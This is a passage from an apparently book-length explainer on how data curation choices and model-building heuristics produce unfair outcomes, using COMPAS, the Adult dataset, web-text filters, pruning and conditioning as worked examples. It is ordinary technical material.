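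In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by assessment date and noticed that everyone in the dataset assessed after 1 April 2014 had reoffended. ProPublica had kept defendants if it could observe them for two years or if they reoffended within two years. People assessed after that date could meet only the second condition. ProPublica therefore kept 998 reoffenders it should have left out, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

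This error multiplies the odds of reoffending in the formula above by 3,251/2,253, or 1.44. A model trained on the files would predict a 50 per cent risk for a defendant whose true risk is 41 per cent. This assumes that the extra reoffenders resemble the others, which is plausible because 62 per cent of the extra reoffenders had a medium or high score, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

| Percentage of defendants | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
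|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51 | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63 | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8 | 44.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

ProPublica's best-known finding was that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have a worrying risk score. Barenstein found that correcting the error does not change this finding, because the error added only people who reoffended. If a low score counts as the favourable decision, the opportunity gap is 21 points with or without the error. The mistake is good evidence that one line of processing can badly distort a dataset, but not that the distortion fell mainly on one race, since it raised the reoffending rate by about as much for Black defendants as for white ones.

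Where the data comes from also matters. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models on census data from one US state, tested them on another, and found that accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen. They also found that more data did not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. The Compas files come from a single county, so researchers who use them to represent American justice are relying on a very local sample.

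### Cut-offs and votes that produce the label

Many labels are made by applying a cutoff to a number, and somebody has to choose the cutoff. Suppose that in group A, 10 of every 100 borrowers miss at least one instalment and 4 miss three or more. In group B, 25 of every 100 miss at least one, because their employers often pay late, but only 5 miss three or more. If the bank counts a single missed instalment as a default, the repayment rate is 90 per cent for group A and 75 per cent for group B. If it counts only three or more, the same payment records give rates of 96 and 95 per cent.

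The Adult dataset labels people by whether their income was above $50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used it by the time Ding and colleagues traced it to a 1994 census survey and rebuilt it with people's actual incomes. The median income that year was $26,000. The $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so only about one in nine women earned more.

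A high cut-off makes a model look unusually accurate for these groups. In the experiments by Ceccon's team, logistic regression was 85 per cent accurate overall, 91.4 per cent for Black people and 92.7 per cent for women, yet it missed almost half of the high-earning women. A model can miss that many and still be accurate for women, because a program that answered "below $50,000" for every woman would be right about 89 per cent of the time.

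Ding and colleagues then varied the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. The approval gap and the opportunity gap both changed substantially, and so did the accuracy lost by closing them. Equalising the groups' approval rates reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off near $25,000 than at one near $50,000, so a developer who tests a remedy on the original dataset may underestimate how much accuracy it sacrifices. Later researchers could choose their own cut-off. *FETA* (2022), which presents a method for training fair neural networks, used $30,000 because unfairness was most severe around that point. That choice makes the test demanding, but it is no more neutral than the original cut-off.

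Other labels come from people who judge a text or image. Curators usually ask several annotators and keep the majority view. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators know the dialect of a message and recognise it as a joke, while the rest take it for an insult. With three annotators chosen at random, the chance that at least two see the joke is $3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3$, or about 10 per cent. For such messages, a reading held by 20 per cent of annotators therefore determines only about 10 per cent of the labels.

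Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" on subjective questions. Another interviewee found that local experts labelled photographs of buildings much better than outsiders did. For such tasks, hiring more annotators from the same background would make the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

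### Merging or dropping small groups

Analysts often simplify a protected characteristic before measuring anything. Suppose a bank approves 70 per cent of its majority applicants, 70 per cent of the 450 applicants from one minority and 30 per cent of the 50 from another. If the analyst merges the two minorities into "other", their joint approval rate is 66 per cent. The report then shows a 4-point gap between the majority and "other", and omits the 40-point gap between the majority and the smaller minority.

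This practice is standard even in research on fairness. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 publications, 59 of which used the Compas data and explained how they handled race. The data have six racial categories. Thirty-eight of the 59 publications dropped some of the groups, 20 merged groups, and only one left the categories unchanged. No other publication kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

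Merging small groups can be reasonable, because a rate calculated from 11 people is nearly meaningless and publishing it could reveal who they are. Simson and colleagues accept that results for small groups are unstable, but recommend reporting the uncertainty instead of hiding the group. That seems right for an audit, where readers can at least see from a wide margin of error that nobody knows how the system treats these people.

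The review also found that half of the 262 prediction experiments did not state clearly which features they had used. Of 22 publications that used the German credit data, 10 reported results by sex, although sex cannot be determined from the dataset. Guha and colleagues derived sex from the same column as those 10 publications, so their results by sex for this dataset deserve little weight.

### Running every defensible version of the data

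The number of possible versions of the data multiplies with each of these choices, creating what statisticians call a garden of forking paths. Psychologists introduced *multiverse analysis* to deal with this problem after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. The analyst lists the decisions and the reasonable options for each, runs the analysis for every combination, and looks at the spread of results. Simson (2026) stresses in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* that developers often do not recognise these steps as decisions.

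Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to a model that predicts which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied nine decisions: which protected characteristics to leave out, which small racial groups to drop from the training data, whether to rescale numbers, how to group ages and incomes, how to encode categories, which type of model to use, how to divide people between training and test data, and where to put the decision threshold. The options multiply to

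$$4\times5\times2\times4\times4\times2\times4\times4\times3=61{,}440$$

combinations. For each, the team compared the racial groups' true positive rates and false positive rates, and recorded the largest difference between any two groups. The result ranged from 0, which means equal treatment on this measure, to 1, the worst possible score. A developer who saw all the results could simply pick a favourable one.

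Little of this wide range came from preparing the records. The method of dividing people between training and test data explained 37.5 per cent of the variation, the decision threshold 8.1 per cent, and the interaction of the two another 31.3 per cent. Dropping small racial groups from the training data was not among the ten largest effects.

Part of the spread is probably an artefact of tiny groups. The smallest racial group made up 0.01 per cent of the data, so a test set of 30,000 people would contain about three of its members. Their error rate could only be zero, a third, two-thirds or one. Because the measure takes the largest difference between any two groups, one misclassified person could change the result drastically, and how the data is split determines who is in the test set.

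A smaller experiment by Simson and colleagues better isolates the effect of data preparation. They found nine papers that used the same records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing but prepared them in seven different ways. The papers differed in which of two versions of the file they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected characteristic, and where they divided ages. The team trained the same 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings largely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average for the fairness rankings was 0.04, so the fairest model under one preparation could be among the least fair under another.

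Some of the low correlation in that comparison is expected. A model that is fair to the young may not be fair to the unmarried, so rankings should differ when the protected characteristic changes. The low correlation is still a serious problem for anyone who reads that a method "works on the Bank dataset", because they cannot tell from the name which question the researchers asked.

The same instability affects the choice of remedy. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods for making models fairer, using 136 combinations of dataset and protected characteristic and 5,440 models in total. No method was consistently best, and many changed fairness and performance by no more than 0.01. The strength of the proxies was the dataset property that mattered across all the methods. The project also supplies 44 datasets with documented default settings for missing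 values, label cut-offs and merged groups, so that researchers who depart from them have to do so openly.

### Filters for text and images from the web

Language models and image generators learn from billions of web pages, too many for people to read, so developers filter them by machine, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes every page that contains a forbidden word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the blocklist behind C4, a large collection of English web text. The list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets estimated each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those in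 White-aligned English.

After filtering, 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4 were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the figure would have been about 0.11 per cent without the blocklist. The blocklist therefore cut the share by more than a third, but most of the scarcity had other causes, such as which pages exist, which ones the collectors gathered, and how well a model trained on tweets recognises dialect in longer writing.

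A quality classifier replaces the word list with a learned score. Developers choose texts they regard as good and train a model to tell them apart from random web pages. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI used logistic regression on words and short phrases. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter using Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages popular on Reddit as the good examples. Reddit's users, who in 2016 were 71 per cent male and mostly under 30, therefore helped define what counted as quality.

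The team then scored 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban postcodes tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of news sources or with literary prizes.

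The study shows how where authors live can affect which texts a filter selects, even when the data contain no addresses, because topic and style vary with place. But the scores come from a replica of GPT-3's filter, and the newspapers are not a representative sample of American writing or even of school newspapers, so the study does not show how much text by poorer or rural authors GPT-3's developers discarded.

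Developers often filter image-caption pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. They keep the pairs with the highest similarity. This removes pictures with irrelevant captions, but also good pairs that CLIP scores poorly because it saw few like them in training. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited this filter on CommonPool, the raw collection of the DataComp project, and found that it removed items linked to some underrepresented groups at higher rates than those linked to overrepresented groups. The study had to infer which group each item belonged to, so mistakes in those inferences carry over into the results.

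A filter makes a group's under-representation worse if it removes that group's images at a higher rate than others. If a group appears in 5 per cent of the images, and the filter removes 80 per cent of those images but only 60 per cent of the rest, the group's share falls to 2.6 per cent. A developer who then uses the resulting model to filter the next collection could lose still more of the group's images.

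### What filtering keeps out

Developers can fairly reply to these findings that unfiltered web data are full of material nobody should train on, so switching the filters off would not be a responsible way to keep the dialects they remove. Gururangan and colleagues list pornography and hate speech, as well as harmless clutter such as repeated privacy policies. A curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues recalled that people had found links to child sexual abuse images in a widely used benchmark dataset.

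C4's blocklist filter kept 58 per cent of pages in African American English and 94 per cent of those in White-aligned English. This difference resembles an approval gap, and it does not show how many pages the filter removed wrongly. The fairer test is an opportunity gap, which would compare only the acceptable pages in each dialect. Measuring that gap requires someone to judge which pages are acceptable, which is hard because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another.

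*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* estimates that 31 per cent of the pages removed by the blocklist were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers checked a sample of removed pages by hand and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. The harmless pages included discussions of same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages were thus of the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people, so the researchers recommend against blocklists. Developers could answer much of the criticism by checking a sample of what each filter removes for each social group before they train on the rest.

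### Balancing is also curation

A common way to balance a skewed dataset is to discard or copy records, but this can distort the model's predictions. Suppose the bank, which has 17,800 repaid loans and 2,200 defaulted ones, discards 15,600 repaid loans at random to make the numbers equal. The odds of repayment in the remaining data are about an eighth of their true value. A model trained on that data gives a borrower with a 90 per cent chance of repaying a score of only 53 per cent, and only people with a true chance of at least 97 per cent reach the threshold of 80 per cent.

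The bank can reverse this distortion by recording how many loans it discarded and adjusting the odds accordingly. If it doesn't, the effect on each group depends on how many of the group's members have true chances between 80 and 97 per cent. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) likewise warns that discarding records at random to balance the labels may have undesired effects on fairness.

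Balancing the groups instead of the labels does not correct the distortion caused by deleting incomplete files. The bank could copy group B's remaining 2,400 loans until they matched group A's 15,200, but 77.5 per cent of the copies would still be repaid loans, when the true share is 85 per cent. A curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues also raised the concern that a model trained on balanced data has to work in an unbalanced world. Balancing does not make a dataset neutral, though it can still be useful, for example to measure errors in a small group more precisely.

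### Why curators keep making these choices

Interviews by Zhao and colleagues suggest that ignorance of the problem is only part of the explanation. Many of the interviewees, who had set out to build fair datasets of text or images, described compromises they disliked. Several used categories they considered too coarse, such as binary gender in medical data, because the existing records had no finer ones. One included only Spanish and Arabic after failing to find training data in other languages.

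Money was a constant obstacle. One curator struggled to recruit medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even at $75 to $100 an hour. Another spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. Collecting images in poorly connected regions might mean supplying smartphones and hiring local staff. Scraping the web is much cheaper, but the countries that upload the most pictures dominate the resulting dataset.

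The curators also said that machine learning researchers gain more recognition for new models than for careful data, and that few users want a small dataset, even if it is fair. One curator who worked with commercial clients described the clients' attitude as "why do I need to care about that last 1%?" These incentives help keep quality filters in use. Another curator knew that the filters remove African American and Hispanic vernacular, but they are the standard way to clean text.

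These accounts explain why the choices persist but cannot show how common each one is. The 30 participants came mostly from North America and Europe, and all had worked on at least one dataset intended to be fair, so they had probably thought more about fairness than most people who build datasets. Few would have faced the bank's problems with tables of loans.

Some of these choices may be easier to change than the curators' budgets. Simson describes a study in which laypeople, rather than developers, chose between options for preparing data and building a model. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and their input was particularly effective at preventing the removal of small groups.

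## Models built on faulty rules of thumb

A model can treat groups unequally even if its data are accurate and properly collected. Developers rely on heuristics, simplifications that usually work well overall but can still fail one group. They minimise the average error without checking the error for each group, assume that features relate to the outcome in the same way for everyone, and stop training when progress slows. They also shrink finished models to run on cheaper hardware and replace hard optimisation problems with easier ones.

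### Predicting aptitude from a résumé

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* gives a synthetic example with no faults in its data, so any discrimination must have another cause. A company has records of 1,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Each record contains the applicant's true aptitude, $y$, and a score for résumé quality, $x$. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The résumé score is aptitude plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The company fits a straight line that predicts aptitude from the résumé score alone, by minimizing the average squared error.

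With unlimited data, that line is $\hat{y}=\tfrac{2}{3}x$. Its slope is less than 1 because a very good résumé is partly luck, so the safest guess lies closer to the overall average of zero. Group A's average résumé score is 1, so its average prediction is 0.67, a third of a point too low. Group B's average prediction is −0.67, a third of a point too high. The paper measures discrimination by the difference between the groups' average errors:

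$$E[\hat{y}-y\mid A]-E[\hat{y}-y\mid B]=-\tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\approx-0.67$$

Neither imbalance nor biased records can be the cause, because the groups are the same size and the recorded aptitudes are correct. In the paper's test of whether the sample was too small, the average gap across 10,000 generated training sets of 1,000 applicants each was −0.67, the same as with infinite data.

The paper also correctly rules out the straight line as the cause, but its reason is not quite right. It says that no predictor of any shape has a lower squared error, but the best predictor for two overlapping groups like these is a slight curve, $\hat{y}=\tfrac12\left(x+\tanh\tfrac{x}{2}\right)$. Even that curve would leave a gap of about −0.65.

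The remaining explanation is the objective, which is to minimise squared error. The line $\hat{y}=x$ has an average error of zero in both groups, but its average squared error is 1, compared with 0.67 for the fitted line, so a computer given this objective will never select it.

Whether the fitted line discriminates depends on how discrimination is measured. The line gives identical predictions to people with identical résumés, which some would call fair. But among applicants with the same résumé score, those in group A are on average one point more able. The line also disadvantages the more able group, which is not the usual pattern in complaints about discrimination.

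The same paper also used real data, predicting the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exam scores. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Switching to a more complex model did not remove this gap, but limiting the gap during training did. Unlike in the synthetic example, faults in the data could have contributed, since the exams may measure men's and women's preparation differently.

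### One line for two different groups

Minimising the average error does more damage when a feature relates to the outcome differently in different groups. Suppose the bank predicts a repayment score from the length of a borrower's credit history, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Among people who grew up in the country, the score rises by one unit for each extra unit of history. Among recent immigrants, who make up 10 per cent of borrowers, history and score are unrelated.

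Let $a$ be the correct slope for the majority, $b$ the correct slope for the minority, and $\pi$ the minority's share. If both groups have the same average and spread of histories and repay equally well on average, the slope with the lowest average squared error is

$$w=(1-\pi)a+\pi b$$

Using this slope adds a squared error of $\pi^2(a-b)^2$ for the majority and $(1-\pi)^2(a-b)^2$ for the minority. With a 10 per cent minority, the minority's added error is 81 times the majority's, whatever the two slopes are. In the bank's case the fitted slope is 0.9, and the added errors are 0.01 and 0.81.

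So far the immigrants' scores are inaccurate but not too low on average, because they are too high for those with long histories and too low for those with short ones, and these errors cancel out. But if immigrants' histories are one unit shorter on average, the fitted slope becomes 0.83. Immigrants' scores are then 0.74 too low on average, while everyone else's are 0.08 too high.

Collecting more loans in the same proportions would not change the line. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show that each group's influence on the weights during training is proportional to its share of the data. Equal shares would not solve the bank's problem either, because in the version with equal histories the slope would become 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. The bank needs a model that allows each group its own slope. The finding by Ceccon's team that underrepresentation does little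 harm does not extend to such cases.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses how random error from a limited sample affects a linear model that two groups share. If the groups' features have the same spread and correlations, this error raises both groups' expected loss equally, even if one group supplied most of the data. If the features differ, the same error in the weights can raise one group's expected loss more than the other's.

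A single model used for every group can also favour one of them because the available features predict that group's outcomes more accurately. In *Unfair AI*, Haider and Clifton imagine a college where test scores identify qualified white applicants very well, while school grades identify qualified applicants from other groups less well. They generated balanced data in which 25 per cent of each group qualified, and trained several models, including one designed to reduce unfairness. That model selected 25.0 per cent of the favoured group and 21.4 per cent of the other.

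The opportunity gap is much larger than the 3.6-point approval gap. The published error rates imply that the model selected about 99 per cent of qualified applicants in the favoured group but only about 68 per cent in the disadvantaged group. It also selected more unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, which brought the overall approval rates closer together.

### Predictions more lopsided than the data

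Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions differ more between groups than its training data does. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no decisions is enough to cause it. If 82 per cent of group A and 78 per cent of group B repay their loans, and a bank knows only a proxy for each applicant's group, then requiring a predicted repayment chance of at least 80 per cent approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, which turns a 4-point difference in repayment into a 100-point difference in approvals.

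In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) distinguish avoidable from unavoidable amplification, which they measure by how much more often a model predicts a class than the class occurs. Amplification is unavoidable when the features carry so little information that the most accurate strategy is to guess the more common class nearly every time. Any correction would then make the model less accurate. In one of their calculations, a class that makes up 75 per cent of cases receives about 99 per cent of the predictions.

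The avoidable kind comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. With too little data, it gives too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the outcome. If most of these features point towards the same class, together they make the model overpredict that class. In a synthetic test with two equally common classes and 1,000 weak features, the model predicted one class 24 percentage points too often.

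The effect also appeared in photographs. A neural network trained to predict which celebrities people had labelled "attractive" applied that label 7.7 percentage points too often. Removing the influence of weak features cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent. On a set of colon data, however, the same remedy reduced the excess only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

Leino and colleagues changed the training method while keeping the data the same, which gives unusually clear evidence that the method matters. A support vector classifier trained by gradient descent showed the skew, while one trained by another standard algorithm showed little. But they measured a skew between predicted classes, not between social groups. Such a skew becomes discrimination only if the model overpredicts the unfavourable class more for one group than another.

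Later studies measured groups directly. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) found that logistic regression trained on the Compas data amplified the racial disparity in the records by 20.6 per cent, measured by the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The model added this disparity to the bias already in the records.

Wang and colleagues studied models that score school science answers. High-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, and the models tended to score such answers too low. The team attributes this to training that rewards the phrasing of fluent speakers as well as knowledge of science.

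Amplification is common but far from universal. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared group differences in language models with those in real-world data, and found that the models amplified 15 to 44 per cent of the effects tested. The remaining effects were weaker in the models or reversed. One model associated minorities with higher marijuana use, although the real-world data showed the opposite. It may have learned that stereotype from its training text, so this case is weak evidence for a fault in the model itself.

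### Stopping training early

Training usually stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, or when the average loss has almost stopped falling. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) prove in *When majority rules, minority loses* that, under strong imbalance, training can stop before the model has learned much about the minority. The majority carries most of the weight in the average loss, so the early steps mostly fit the majority. Near the solution that fits the majority alone, which they call a stereotypical predictor, the steps become tiny and training appears to have finished.

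They tested this on a set of images in which the minority made up about 3 per cent. They first trained a neural network on the majority alone, then continued with all the data. Reaching the corresponding solution for all the data took another 469 passes on average, although the weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6 per cent. An entire training run commonly lasts a few hundred passes.

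Longer training does not always help, though. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare one shared model with separate models for each group. In their theory, a shared model can widen the gap in errors between groups even if the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations. Longer training generally widens the gap further when the model has more parameters than training examples, but tends to narrow it in smaller models.

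They also report a case where sharing helped. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, but a shared network did about equally well on both, because it could apply what it learned from the cleaner red examples. Whether sharing helps or harms depends on the model and the data, so developers have to measure each group's error during training.

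### Compressing a finished model

Large neural networks are expensive to run, so developers compress them. Pruning deletes weights, usually those closest to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. Both rest on the assumption that a small loss of average accuracy is harmless.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a network that decides whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training images, compared with 14 per cent for blond people not labelled male. Pruning the network by deleting 95 per cent of its weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 per cent. The table gives error rates before and after pruning, calculated from the published baseline and relative changes.

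| Group | All errors (%) | Non-blonds called blond (%) | Blonds missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.4 → 3.0 | 0.9 → 1.4 | 62.7 → 67.9 |
| Not male | 7.2 → 8.9 | 4.1 → 4.4 | 19.1 → 26.8 |
| Young | 5.2 → 6.2 | 2.6 → 2.7 | 21.4 → 28.6 |
| Not young | 5.7 → 7.8 | 3.2 → 4.3 | 24.5 → 33.1 |

The paper emphasises that the rate at which the network wrongly called people blond rose by 50 per cent for men and 6 per cent for everyone else. That comparison overstates the difference, because the men's rate started below 1 per cent and rose by half a percentage point. Total errors rose by about a quarter in both groups, and the share of blond people the network missed rose more for those not labelled male. The results for age are stronger evidence, because errors rose by 2.1 points for older people and 1.1 for younger ones, and the older group did worse on all three measures.

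Pruning does more harm to rare classes, and *Prune Responsibly* (2020) found that it also did more harm to classes that are complex and therefore hard to recognise. But according to *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), developers can remove up to 90 per cent of a network's weights without adding bias if they prune across the whole network and then train it further.

Recent studies of language models have had mixed results. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantisation slightly increased stereotypes and unfair decisions in generated text, mostly under aggressive compression. On a test with ambiguous questions, storing weights in 3 bits raised one Llama model's bias score from 3.8 to 13.0, out of a maximum of 100, while a Qwen model's score stayed at 2.2. The Llama model also lost 20 points on a general knowledge test,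 which its developers would have noticed. Outside the tests of fair decisions, the gaps between social groups barely changed.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantised versions of them. Up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, even though the overall score stayed about the same. Bias rose by up to 18.6 per cent for some groups and fell by up to 14.1 per cent for others, but the changes did not generally tend towards more bias. The original model's low-confidence answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change. Both studies used fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

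### Replacing a hard problem with an easier one

Some training problems are too hard to solve exactly, so developers solve a relaxation, an easier problem that permits every solution the original permits and usually more. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) adds that, in a minimisation problem, the relaxed objective must never be higher than the original objective for any solution the original permits. The relaxation's best solution may therefore look better than any the original permits, and may violate the original's constraints.

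Suppose the bank wants a scorecard with whole-number points that its staff can add up by hand. The developer first solves an easier problem, in which the points can take any value, and then rounds the results. If a record of paying rent on time was worth 0.4 points, rounding reduces it to zero. The average loss may hardly change if most borrowers have mortgages, but renters lose the best evidence in their favour.

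An approximation algorithm finds a nearly optimal solution and guarantees how close it is to the optimum. Suppose the optimal solution has an average loss of 0.30 for both the majority and a minority that makes up 10 per cent of the population. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 5 per cent of the optimum can then have an overall average loss of up to 0.315. The guarantee still holds if the whole increase falls on the minority, whose loss then rises by 50 per cent, to 0.45, while the majority's stays at 0.30.

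Attempts to make a model fair can suffer from the same problem. Directly limiting the gap between two groups' approval rates is awkward because a tiny change in a weight can flip a decision, so a developer may require equal average scores instead. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half 0.6, while everyone in group B scores 0.75. The averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.8 approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

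Laufer and colleagues object to calling the solution of a relaxed problem "optimal" without qualification, omitting error bounds, and using an approximation on a type of problem it was not designed for. They think these shortcuts are more common in companies that value speed than in published research. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often the shortcuts lead to discrimination.

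### Are these data problems after all?

Better data would fix several of these faults. In the résumé example, averaging four independent measures of the same quality would shrink the gap from 0.67 to 0.22. Haider and Clifton's college could look for a feature that identifies qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group as well as test scores do in the other group. Wang and colleagues reduced the underscoring by generating artificial high-scoring answers in the style of English learners, which helped about as much as adding real ones.

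"More data" can mean more people or more facts about each person. A million more résumé scores of the same kind would leave the gap at 0.67, and a million more loans in the same proportions would leave the bank's slope at 0.9. Extra facts about each person help only if the model can use them. If the bank recorded how long each borrower had lived in the country, a formula that only added points for that feature would still apply the same credit-history slope to everyone.

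The sceptic also confuses a possible remedy with the cause. Without changing the photographs, Hooker and colleagues changed a model's errors by deleting weights, and Leino and colleagues reduced a skew by removing weak features. The data cannot explain a difference between two models trained on identical data. The sceptic's case is strongest for the blind résumé model, because no predictor based on the résumé score alone can close the gap without increasing the squared error. The company can either obtain more information about each applicant or accept less accurate predictions to narrow the gap.

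## Training problems whose solution shifts with small changes in the data

The line that predicts aptitude from résumés discriminates in much the same way every time the company fits it, because the discrimination comes from the objective. Other training problems are unstable, so replacing a few loans in the training data can change the solution.

### Well-posed problems and the condition number

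A problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. The idea goes back to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard in 1902. Fitting a model can violate any of these conditions. If every borrower with an unpaid phone bill defaulted and everyone else repaid, logistic regression has no best weights, because larger weights always give a lower loss. If the bank's files list both monthly and annual income, infinitely many pairs of weights give the same predictions. If the loss function has two minima that are almost equally low, replacing one loan can change which is lower and make the best weights jump.

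A problem can meet all three conditions and still be very sensitive to small changes in the data. The *condition number* is the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative change. If the condition number is 2, a 1 per cent change in the data changes the solution by at most about 2 per cent.

### Two features that carry almost the same information

Suppose the bank predicts a repayment score from income and from a residence score, which is higher in wealthier districts. It standardises all three, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between income and residence, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their correlations with repayment. Least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives income and residence the weights

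$$w_1=\frac{c_1-\rho c_2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{c_2-\rho c_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the correlation $\rho$ between income and residence is 0.99, and each correlates with repayment at 0.50. Each then gets a weight of 0.25. If the bank replaces some loans in the data, and the correlations with repayment become 0.51 for income and 0.49 for residence, the weight on income rises to 1.25 and the weight on residence falls to −0.75.

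The condition number of this problem is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, or 199. The example is the worst case, since a 2 per cent change in the correlations changes the weights by 398 per cent, which is 199 times as much. If income and residence correlated at only 0.50, the condition number would be 3, and the same change would move the weights from 0.33 each to 0.35 and 0.31.

Unstable weights can mislead an auditor, who would conclude from the first fit that living in a wealthy district helps an applicant and from the second that it hurts. The weights do not by themselves harm any applicant, but their instability can change some applicants' scores. Someone with an income of +1 and a residence score of +1 gets 0.50 from both models, while the score of a high earner in a poor district, with an income of +1 and a residence score of −1, rises from 0 to 2.0. If the correlations had moved the other way,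 to 0.49 and 0.51, the high earner's score would have dropped to −2.0.

In this example, each person's score changes by income minus residence. That difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so most scores hardly change, and a difference of 2 would be extraordinarily rare. But a difference of 0.2 is common, and it is enough to reverse a borderline decision.

These changes can also alter the gap in average scores between groups. Suppose landlords used to keep group B out of the wealthier districts, so that its members' incomes are on average 0.2 higher than their residence scores. The first change in the correlations would raise the group's average score by 0.2, and the opposite change would lower it by the same amount. If the differences between income and residence averaged zero in both groups, individual scores would still change but the gap would not.

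A measure of fairness can be ill-conditioned too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) examines measures that average the ratio $p/(1-p)$ over everyone, where $p$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a person belongs to the privileged group. If one person's $p$ rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, the ratio rises from 999 to 9,999. A few ratios this large can dominate the average, so an auditor could see a large change in measured fairness even though no decision changed.

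### How much one record can change a model

The condition number describes a particular dataset. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined stability as a property of the training method. A method has *uniform stability* $\beta$ if leaving out any one record changes the loss on any possible case by at most $\beta$:

$$|\ell(f_S,z)-\ell(f_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta$$

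Here $f_S$ is the model fitted to the training set $S$, $f_{S\setminus i}$ is the model fitted without record $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on case $z$. The inequality must hold for every training set, record and case. They call a method stable if $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of records. They wanted to show when a model's error on its training data is a reliable guide to its error on new cases, and they did not consider groups.

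Methods that simply minimise the average training error are not stable in this sense. A method becomes stable if it also penalises large weights, which is a form of *regularisation*. For least squares with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the bound is

$$\beta\le\frac{2K^2B^2}{\lambda m}$$

if outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and $B$, and the squares of a person's features never add up to more than $K^2$. With $B=1$, $K^2=2$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 20,000 loans, removing one loan changes the squared error on any applicant by at most 0.002. With 200 loans the bound is 0.2.

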